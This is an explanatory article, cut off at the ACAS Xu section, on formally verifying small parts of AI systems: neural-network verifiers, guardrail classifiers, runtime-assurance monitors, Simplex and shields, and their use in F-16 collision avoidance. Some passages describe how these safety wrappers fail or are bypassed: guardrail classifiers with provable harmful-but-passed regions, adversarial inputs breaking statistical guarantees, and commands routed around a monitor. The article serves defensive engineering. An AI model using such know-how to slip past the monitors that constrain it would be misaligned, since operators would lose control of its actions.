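# Formal verification of bounded AI subsystems: filters, classifiers and robot safety wrappers

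## What can be proved about part of an AI system

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets a precise statement of what the system should do, in every case the statement covers and not only in those someone has tested. Computer scientists have applied it to ordinary software and hardware for decades, and have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler. Systems built around AI are harder to verify because they rely mainly on a trained model with millions or billions of numerical parameters, which an optimisation procedure set, not a programmer. Nobody can yet prove that a large model of this sort behaves safely, but engineers can prove things about smaller parts of the system, such as a filter on incoming text or a limit on how a robot arm moves near a person.

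The *learned component* of such a system is the trained model whose behaviour nobody has proved. A *wrapper* is a small part that sits before or after it and can block, replace or alter its inputs or outputs.

### Model, specification and argument

A formal proof needs a model of the system, a specification, and an argument that connects them. The model is a mathematical description of the system, such as the function that a neural network's weights compute or an aircraft's equations of motion. The specification states precisely what property is to be proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form for problems in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, and a condition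 that its outputs must meet whenever the input condition holds. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the input condition might be that every pixel is within some small distance of its value in a particular picture of a 7, and the output condition might be that "7" still gets the highest score. The argument must show that the network's output meets the output condition for every picture that meets the input condition.

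Testing runs the network on some of those pictures. A billion tests would still leave nearly all of them untried, and one that fails may be among those left. Edsger Dijkstra said in 1970 that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain, a remark that Donaldson (2026) repeats in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Where failures must be very rare, testing cannot even provide enough statistical evidence. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) estimates that traditional verification of neural networks that fly aircraft would require hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

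Proofs have also historically taken a lot of work. The verified kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and its proofs run to about 165,000 lines. The work required is now falling. Donaldson judges that language models became sharply better at writing formal proofs in late 2025. A conventional program checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

Making proofs easier does not correct an inaccurate model or a mistaken specification. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a system's equations are invalid when the real system departs significantly from them. They also distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. A specification can be precise and still miss what its author meant, in which case even a flawless proof would give false assurance.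 The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when plain-language requirements were automatically translated into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, 96.1% of the results were grammatical but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

### Why a large model has no such proof

Size is one obstacle to verification. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the properties to be checked allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify than other networks of the same size. The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark used two image models that its proposers had cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Verifiers typically work through a network layer by layer, computing limits on what each layer can output. Kezins,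 Ekka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that the errors in these limits accumulate with depth until the final limits are too loose to be informative.

One result near the current limit involves GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that GPT-2's next word stays the same when its input changes very slightly, within a radius of 0.002. The method succeeded for 40% of 50 test inputs. Its reliability depended on a safety factor. Some certificates were false when the factor was 1.5. None were false at 2.0 in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model, so the evidence that these certificates are correct comes from testing.

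The other obstacle is that there is no precise statement of "harmful" or "helpful" to prove, however fast verifiers become. For images, "every pixel close to the original" is a crude but usable way to describe pictures that should get the same answer. Text has no equivalent, since inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore substitute an *oracle*, a procedure that labels each response harmful or harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) lists a set of banned words, a trained classifier and human moderators as possible oracles. Any theorem about the model then depends on what the oracle would label harmful, including its mistakes.

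Once an oracle is fixed, some rigorous results about large models are possible. A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of ten tokens, far too many to list, but most of them are extremely unlikely. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore explores the most likely continuations first. The total probability of the finished replies that the oracle has accepted is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable reply, and adding the probability of everything still unexplored gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold whenever the search stops, and the method runs on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. However, each pair of bounds applies to only one prompt, and users can write any prompt they like.

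A comparison with Keystone, a project that Donaldson and others have begun, shows how much depends on the specification. Keystone aims to prove that the software serving a language model computes exactly the function that the model's weights define. This is a large undertaking, but the goal is clear because the function is ordinary mathematics. A successful proof would rule out a class of software faults, but it would not show whether a correctly computed answer is dangerous.

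### Parts small enough to prove

Both obstacles are smaller at several points in a system's handling of a request. The first is the input check, which can be as simple as rejecting any text that contains a token from a fixed list. Such a check is easy to specify exactly and prove correct, but it doesn't stop a harmful request that uses none of the listed tokens.

A proof about a small classifier can cover more. One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, contains sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. A larger language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier sorts these lists into two classes, such as questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine and questions that do not. Its proposers generated rewordings of each relevant sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points in the 30-dimensional space, and asked verifiers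 to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. They suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of more complex models. However, the proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

Kezins and colleagues apply a similar idea to guardrail classifiers, the models that screen requests to a chatbot for harmful content. They analyse only the transformer's last step, a weighted sum followed by a threshold, which is simple enough to verify exactly. For all three classifiers they trained, they found points inside the region of harmful content that the last step would label harmless.

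The learned component's proposed actions then go through a check. A software agent acts by issuing structured commands, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. A rule like "no payment above 100 dollars to a recipient who is not on this list" has an exact meaning even if the reasoning that led to the command is opaque.

The approach has its longest record in controlling physical motion. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this episode, in which the unverified component was the pilot, to introduce the switching arrangement that the next section describes. They stress that its proof does not depend on the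 inner workings of whatever is flying the aircraft. The wrapper therefore gets no harder to prove as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they replace the controller. Rowanhill and colleagues add that the argument covers only the hazards that the wrapper's constraints exclude, so a system that prevents collisions with the ground, for example, does not protect against running out of fuel.

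### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A toy network shows how a verifier can check infinitely many inputs at once. Its input x can be any number between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest verification method, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It gives a range of [0, 1] for both a and b, and therefore [0, 2] for y. The true range of y is [0, 1] because a and b are never both positive, a fact that the separate intervals do not record. The computed range is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every value that can occur and possibly others.

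If the specification is y ≤ 2.5, the interval [0, 2] proves it. If the specification is y ≤ 1.5, the property is true but the interval is too wide to prove it, so an engineer who treats every failed proof as a fault gets a false alarm. Interval arithmetic is *sound*, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. It is not *complete*, because a complete method, given enough time, would prove every true property in its class and refute every false one.

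Splitting the input range at 0 makes it possible to prove y ≤ 1.5. When x lies in [−1, 0], a is 0 and b lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. When x lies in [0, 1], a and b swap roles and y has the same bounds. The specification y ≤ 0.8 is false, so no amount of splitting can prove it, but the input x = 1 refutes it by giving y = 1. Practical verifiers use more refined versions of this combination of bounding and splitting.

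Testing errs in the opposite direction, because it can make a false claim look true. Trying x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives outputs no higher than 0.5, which might suggest that y ≤ 0.8 always holds, but it does not. SobolBox, an entrant in the competition, works roughly this way, but it takes many more samples and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer therefore describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

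The two half-ranges and their bounds also make a small *certificate*, a checkable result showing that a property holds over a stated set of inputs or states. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, which matters because verifiers have bugs too. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so an output extremely close to the limit can fall on either side of it depending on the machine. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want to require a proof with every positive verdict.

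### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee holds *for every case*, meaning that, given the model, no input or state within the stated set violates the specification. The weakest holds *only as observed in tests* and records the results of the tests that were run. Most safety claims about guardrail classifiers are of the weakest type because they rest on red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system. Kezins and colleagues point out that red-teaming rules out only the attacks that were tried.

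A guarantee that holds with a stated probability lies between them. Tests can provide one if they are a random sample of the situations that matter. Suppose a language model answers the same prompt 1,000 times and the oracle labels none of the answers harmful. By the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt is then below about 0.53%, with 99% confidence. If the 1,000 answers were instead to prompts that a tester happened to think of, they would not support such a bound for users in general.

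Many wrappers need a limit on the size of an error instead, for instance how far a sensor's estimate of a position may be from the true position. *Conformal prediction* supplies one from past errors. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rule. Collect K errors on data that played no part in training, known as calibration data, and sort them from smallest to largest. To accept a failure probability δ, take the error at position

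p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 calibration errors and δ = 0.05, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The 95th smallest error is then an upper bound on the next error with a probability of at least 95%.

If nothing distinguishes the new error from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions when they are all sorted, so it lands among the lowest 95 with probability 95/100. This holds for any error distribution and any sensor, though a poor sensor produces a larger bound. If a robot must come within 0.6 metres of an object and the bound on the sensor's error is 0.1 metres, the robot plans to come within 0.5 metres of where the sensor places the object.

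The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. If an engineer collects one set of 99 errors and keeps using it, the bound's true success rate may be somewhat above or below 95%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points if the errors vary continuously. More calibration data narrows the spread. Higher confidence also requires a larger minimum number of errors, because p must not exceed K. A 95% bound needs at least 19, and a bound with a failure probability of one in a billion, the aviation figure, would need at least 999,999,999.

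The guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes the new error from the calibration errors. Formally, they must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same under any reordering. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, names this as its only requirement. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Exchangeability generally fails when the calibration errors come from a simulator and the new one from a real robot, or when the calibration errors come from ordinary requests and the new one from an attacker looking for cases where the system does badly.

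## How a verified wrapper limits an unverified component

The system that rescued the F-16 pilot is an example of *runtime assurance*. A monitor checks each action that a pilot or a learned component proposes. A switch passes on acceptable actions and otherwise gives control to a *fallback controller*, which is simple enough for engineers to prove things about. This arrangement can guarantee safety whatever the learned component does. The proof is a short induction showing that the system starts out safe and no single step can make it unsafe.

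### The induction argument

The proof needs a definition of safety that covers what can happen next as well as the present moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it breaks no rule yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state (the position, speed and anything else the physics depends on) that breaks no rule at the moment, from a smaller *safe set*, which contains the states from which a particular controller can go on obeying the rules for ever. The safe set is an *invariant set*, meaning that once the system is inside it, the controller can keep it there for ever.

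Call the fallback controller's safe set R, for "recoverable". The argument then runs as follows.

1. The system starts in a state in R.
2. At each check, the learned component proposes an action. The monitor works out every state that the action could lead to by the next check. It admits the action only if all of those states are in R and the system breaks no rule on the way.
3. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. The system is in R at that moment, so the fallback can keep it in R.
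4. In both cases the system is in R at the next check, and steps 2 and 3 apply again.

None of these steps depends on how the learned component chose its action, so the system would stay in R even if a random number generator replaced that component. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless say they intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. If the controller proposed something unsafe at every check, the fallback would always be in charge, and the system would be safe but useless. A sensible controller also matters if one of the proof's premises is false.

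### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at 1 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 s. The fallback controller just brakes. A vehicle with speed v and braking rate b stops within v²/2b, which is 0.25 m for this cart. R therefore contains every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least v²/2b.

It would be a mistake to let the cart accelerate whenever the wall is more than 0.25 m away. Once the monitor has admitted a command, it cannot intervene for 0.1 s. In that time an accelerating cart covers 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s, and from that speed it needs 0.3025 m to stop. The monitor must therefore demand 0.105 + 0.3025 = 0.4075 m. In general, with a period T between checks and a proposed acceleration a, it must demand a distance d such that

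d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

The required distance depends on what the learned component proposes. If it proposes a steady 1 m/s, the cart needs only 0.35 m, so a monitor that reads the command can be less strict than one that reads only the cart's position and speed and must allow for full acceleration. More frequent checks also shorten the required distance. With a check every 0.01 s, full acceleration would need about 0.265 m, slightly more than the stopping distance alone.

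Now suppose the cart is 0.40 m from the wall and the learned component proposes full acceleration. The monitor rejects the command and the cart brakes. By the next check it has covered 0.09 m and slowed to 0.8 m/s. It has 0.31 m left and needs 0.16 m to stop, so it is still in R, with the same 0.15 m to spare as before.

### Four premises

The proof is about a mathematical cart, and it carries over to a real one only under four conditions.

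Every action has to pass the check. Suppose the cart is 0.30 m from the wall, in a state that is still in R, and a command to accelerate reaches the motors through a maintenance port that bypasses the monitor. After 0.1 s the cart has 0.195 m left but needs 0.3025 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s, even though the brakes then work perfectly.

The monitor also needs a measurement of the state with a known error bound. If the distance sensor reads 0.05 m too high, a cart 0.36 m from the wall appears to be 0.41 m away. The monitor then allows full acceleration, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.44 m/s. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.05 m can repair the safety argument by raising the required reading to 0.4575 m. Without a bound on the error, no margin is guaranteed to be enough.

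The third premise is that the model of the physical system covers the real conditions. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, a cart that the monitor allowed to accelerate at exactly 0.4075 m from the wall would hit it at about 0.78 m/s. If the engineer assumed the weaker brakes from the start, the monitor would require 0.71 m on dry floors too. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a way to reduce the modelling needed for robots. The method certifies only the recovery mode, so only that mode needs an accurate model, and it leaves the main controller's behaviour unaltered as long as a certified switch to recovery remains possible.

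Finally, the fallback has to act in time. If the brakes engage 0.1 s late and the cart keeps accelerating meanwhile, it needs 0.58 m in all to stop. With only 0.4075 m, it hits the wall at about 0.83 m/s. The monitor's calculations also take time. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), engineers work out at the design stage how long the result of a safety check stays valid, so the running system can schedule its next check without simulating the physics. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automatically generate proofs that the checks are frequent enough and that the system returns to a low level of risk within a bounded time.

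The induction assumes these premises, so engineers have to support them in some other way. Rowanhill and colleagues list the evidence they would collect for a neural network flying a military aircraft. They would support the aircraft model with analysis, review and comparison with more detailed simulations. They would tabulate limits on wind and other disturbances, backed by standards, published literature and expert opinion, and use documentation to support the assumptions about delays. A guarantee that covers every case in the model therefore depends on simulation results and expert judgement when it is applied to an actual aircraft. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, accordingly asks developers to report the safe set, the maximum delay, the sensors the wrapper depends on and how much control the wrapper has over the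 machine. It also says that runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone is not enough.

### From Simplex to shields

The classic version of this design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha (2001) presented under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex has two controllers with different jobs, one for high performance and one for high assurance. Sha questioned the common belief that several diverse versions of the same function make software robust. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

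Sorting a list shows the idea without any physics. Suppose a programmer has a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, the system discards the output and runs the slow program. The final list is therefore correct even if the fast program's output is wrong. Physical systems are harder because a movement can't be undone, so the cart's monitor has to look ahead.

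For most machines, R is much harder to describe than v²/2b. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that avoids writing R down but requires a prediction at every check. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as slamming on the brakes, and a small set of clearly safe states, and the monitor checks that the manoeuvre would bring the system into that set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds this trade-off throughout the Simplex literature. Methods that compute reachable states during operation intervene less but need more computing power, while methods that store a fixed set in advance need less and can run on small processors, but intervene unnecessarily. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) automatically derive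 the switching rule from the mathematical function that proves the fallback safe.

*Shields* apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A controller learning this way on a real machine may do something dangerous before it becomes competent, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a wrapper that enforces the specification both during and after training. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the learner chooses and correct it only if it is unsafe. The specifications are written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

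An algorithm computes a shield by treating the situation as a game between the controller and an environment that always makes the worst possible move. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. For a car heading towards a cliff, the marked states include every position and speed at which braking is already too late. The unmarked states form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in that region, so the earlier induction argument still holds with the winning region in place of R.

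A shield's winning region can be larger than Simplex's R, because it includes every state from which some strategy can keep the system safe, while R includes only those from which the chosen fallback can. If a car is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still swerve round it, its state is outside R for a braking fallback but may be inside the winning region. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the least intrusive shield as one that forbids an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

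This precision is relative to the model, which must be finite and is usually crude. Alshiekh and colleagues do not need to know the environment fully, but their model must allow for everything the real environment might do. The number of states can also grow quickly. Cano and colleagues study rules about speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for a system whose model records only position. To measure jerk, a shield has to compare four successive positions. On a road divided into 100 positions, the obvious method would consider 100⁴ sequences, or 100 million. Cano and colleagues show that remembering three past positions is enough, which reduces the number to a million. They also prove that, in general, no shield can work with a shorter memory.

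### Handing control back

The learned component can safely take over again as soon as the monitor would admit its next proposal, but this can make the cart switch rapidly between braking and accelerating, which engineers call *chattering*. For example, after one period of braking from 0.40 m, the cart is 0.31 m from the wall at 0.8 m/s. Full acceleration from there needs only 0.2875 m, so the monitor would admit it and the cart would accelerate again. A simple remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for keeping it, for instance an extra 0.2 m.

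The opposite policy is a shield that *latches*, meaning that it keeps control once it has taken over. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested this on a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers faults in the steering actuators during flight and adapts to them. For faults within the range it had trained on, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. The controller needs time to adapt, however, and Shojaei found that a latching shield can suppress it even when it is capable of recovering.

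Shojaei's solution is a *recovery deadline*. The shield accounts for the controller's adaptation, and conformal prediction sets the time limit for recovery. With this deadline, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover. The shield's nine temporal-logic rules rely on a predictor that a verification program has checked for soundness, but the deadline has only a statistical guarantee, which applies to new faults that are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Unfamiliar faults are a concern because even a retrained version of the controller recovered from only 57% to 67% of faults outside the original training range.

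*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) gives a condition under which switching must end. It uses a number that measures how far the system is from its goal. A learned step that triggers an intervention can raise this number by at most Δ, and the fallback returns control only when the number is at least δ below its value at the start of the intervention. Steps that the monitor accepts always lower it. If δ is larger than Δ, each cycle of intervention and return lowers the number by at least δ − Δ. With a starting value of 10, δ = 1.5 and Δ = 0.5, there can be at most ten interventions, because the number cannot fall below zero. For a defined class of handovers, the method also limits how many steps the fallback can take before it returns control.

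### Two systems in flight

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to a human pilot. It runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious. Its fallback is the roll and pull-up that saved the student pilot. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system, so the premise that every action passes the check holds only when the pilot does not override it.

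Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, reports that testing up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups, with no failures. If those pull-ups were a random sample of real emergencies, we could be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.32%, using the same formula that gave 0.53% for 1,000 harmless answers. Test flights are not a random sample, and even 0.32% is far above one in a billion. The case for the system depends more on how many crashes it prevents.

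By that measure, Auto GCAS has done well. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than forecast. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Its specification does not cover the causes of the other 25% of deaths.

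The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to start fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. In December 2026 Israel was due to receive it for its F-16s in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), an Israeli news report.

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 training jet during eight flights in April 2026. The agent reacted to live data from an infrared sensor, whereas previous tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. In a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which ran alongside the intercepts, engineers installed an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft's computer and evaluated safety rules meant to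 keep it within limits set by the operators. The induction argument addresses this situation, in which the people responsible for the aircraft did not build the agent. The 27 intercepts are evidence about how well an agent flies, but Ryan does not report how often the safety rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

Shield AI, a defence company, builds a wrapper of this kind for its Hivemind autonomy software and has tested it in flight. Shield AI (2025) describes a set of monitors between Hivemind and the flight controls that intervene when the aircraft risks colliding with the ground or another aircraft. A former NASA engineer who led the agency's development of automatic collision avoidance helped shape the company's approach.

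A related Air Force programme uses a person as the fallback. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that F-16s with a kit for AI control are now flying with a "human on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Aviation's standard for runtime assurance also allows a human to act as the recovery function. This reverses the roles in Auto GCAS and makes the timing premise harder to support. Engineers can measure how quickly a brake or a control surface responds and set an upper bound on that time, but nobody can prove that a supervisor will notice a problem and react within a fixed time.

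## Proving properties of small neural networks

The induction argument in the previous section requires no knowledge of the learned component. But some wrappers contain a trained network of their own, such as a small classifier that decides which requests to let through, and the proof must then cover what that network computes. The verifier must either prove that the network's output meets a specified condition for every input in a specified region, or find an input for which it doesn't.

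Many networks that verifiers handle use only two operations, the weighted sum and the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit). Weighted sums are easy to reason about. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph has a bend at 0, and much of the difficulty of verification comes from not knowing which side of the bend each unit's input will fall on.

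### Intervals and lines

Consider a network with one input s and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

Let s be any number from 0 to 2, and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. The property is true, because y rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1.

Interval arithmetic cannot prove it. ReLU(s) lies between 0 and 2. Since s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(s − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives y a range of −1 to 2. As in the first section's example, this range is too wide because the intervals don't record how the units are related. In this case, both units take the same s as input.

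*Linear bounds* preserve this connection. For each unit, the verifier finds one straight line that is never above the unit's output and another that is never below it. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, s is never negative, so ReLU(s) is exactly s. For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at least α(s − 1) and at most s/2. Because y subtracts this unit, the lower line gives the upper bound on y:

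y ≤ s − α(s − 1)

The right-hand side is largest at s = 2, where it equals 2 − α. With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than before. With α = 0.5 it is 1.5, which is just enough, and with α = 1 it is 1. Also, y is at least s − s/2, which is never negative. With α = 1, the lines therefore bound y between 0 and 1, its exact range.

The CROWN family of verifiers applies this method to whole networks, substituting lines for ReLUs layer by layer. One member, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, though a poor choice can make it loose.

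Linear bounds, like intervals, are sound but incomplete, because sometimes no choice of slope is tight enough to prove a true property. If s ranges from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, both units have their bend inside the range, and the upper line for ReLU(s) is 2(s + 1)/3. The upper bound on y is then 2α at s = −1 and 2 − α at s = 2. The larger of these two values is smallest when α = 2/3, which gives y ≤ 4/3. The true maximum is still 1, so y ≤ 1.2 is true, but these lines cannot prove it.

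### Splitting on a unit

*Branch and bound* deals with such failures by considering cases. The verifier picks a ReLU that could be on either side of its bend and treats the two sides separately. In the original example, with s from 0 to 2, splitting on the second ReLU gives:

- If s ≤ 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If s ≥ 1, the second unit outputs s − 1, so y = s − (s − 1) = 1.

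Together the cases prove that y lies between 0 and 1, and so that y ≤ 1.5.

The proof needs the substitution as well as the split. For s from 1 to 2, plain interval arithmetic puts ReLU(s) between 1 and 2 and ReLU(s − 1) between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is still 2. Cutting this range into smaller pieces tightens the bound slowly, because a piece of width w gives an upper bound of 1 + w. Proving y ≤ 1.5 takes two pieces, proving y ≤ 1.01 takes a hundred, and no finite number proves y ≤ 1.

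Splitting also proves the harder version, in which s starts at −1 and the property is y ≤ 1.2. For s ≥ 1, y is 1 as before. For s ≤ 1, y is ReLU(s), and its upper line is (s + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1. The verifier did not have to split on the first unit because the linear bound was enough to prove the property. Practical verifiers save most of their work this way. They calculate quick bounds for each piece and split it again only if those bounds fail to prove the property there.

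Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has fixed which side of zero each ReLU's input is on, the network is a weighted sum on each piece, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising weighted sums under linear constraints) can determine exactly whether the property holds. A smooth function such as the sigmoid stays curved however finely the verifier splits it, so the verifier may keep splitting for ever if a property holds with no margin.

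### Exact encodings

An engineer can also translate the whole problem for a general-purpose solver. For a logic solver, each ReLU with input z and output r becomes the statement "either z ≤ 0 and r = 0, or z ≥ 0 and r = z". The engineer adds the input range and the opposite of the property, here y > 1.5, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all these constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

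Integer-programming solvers work with inequalities, in which some variables may take only whole values. Let d be 1 if the second ReLU in the example is on and 0 if it is off, and let r be its output. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly for s from 0 to 2:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ s − 1,  r ≤ d,  r ≤ s − d

If d is 0, r must be 0 and s must be at most 1. If d is 1, r must equal s − 1 and s must be at least 1. The solver finds that the maximum of y = s − r under these constraints is 1.

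The constants in the inequalities come from the bounds −1 and 1 on s − 1. Looser bounds would still give a correct encoding, but the solver would have more to search, which is why the two approaches work well together. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, uses integer programming for some smaller networks and gives the solver bounds from α-CROWN. Both kinds of encoding are complete for ReLU networks.

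### Why exact answers can take so long

A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. A method that always did this quickly could also be used to quickly solve some of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

One of these is *3-SAT*. It asks whether true and false can be assigned to a list of variables so that every clause in a formula is true, where each clause is of the form "p or not q or r". Edoardo Manino built a benchmark for the verification competition by turning 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. The idea is simple enough to reconstruct. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

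ReLU(q − p − r)

outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit per clause, the network's first output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can be fractions, which have no meaning in logic, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables x. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between.

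The first output can therefore reach 1 while the second stays at 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could answer every such question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For this reason, the exact problem is called *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

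NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so some questions can still be easy. Manino's benchmark has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and four tools decided all of them in 2026.

The difficulty of proving a property often depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on what the network computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrated this with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property is true, but it makes the property harder to prove. Having fewer undecided ReLUs makes proofs easier, and some developers train networks to be easy to verify.

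### Collision avoidance and Reluplex

This field became well known through work on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

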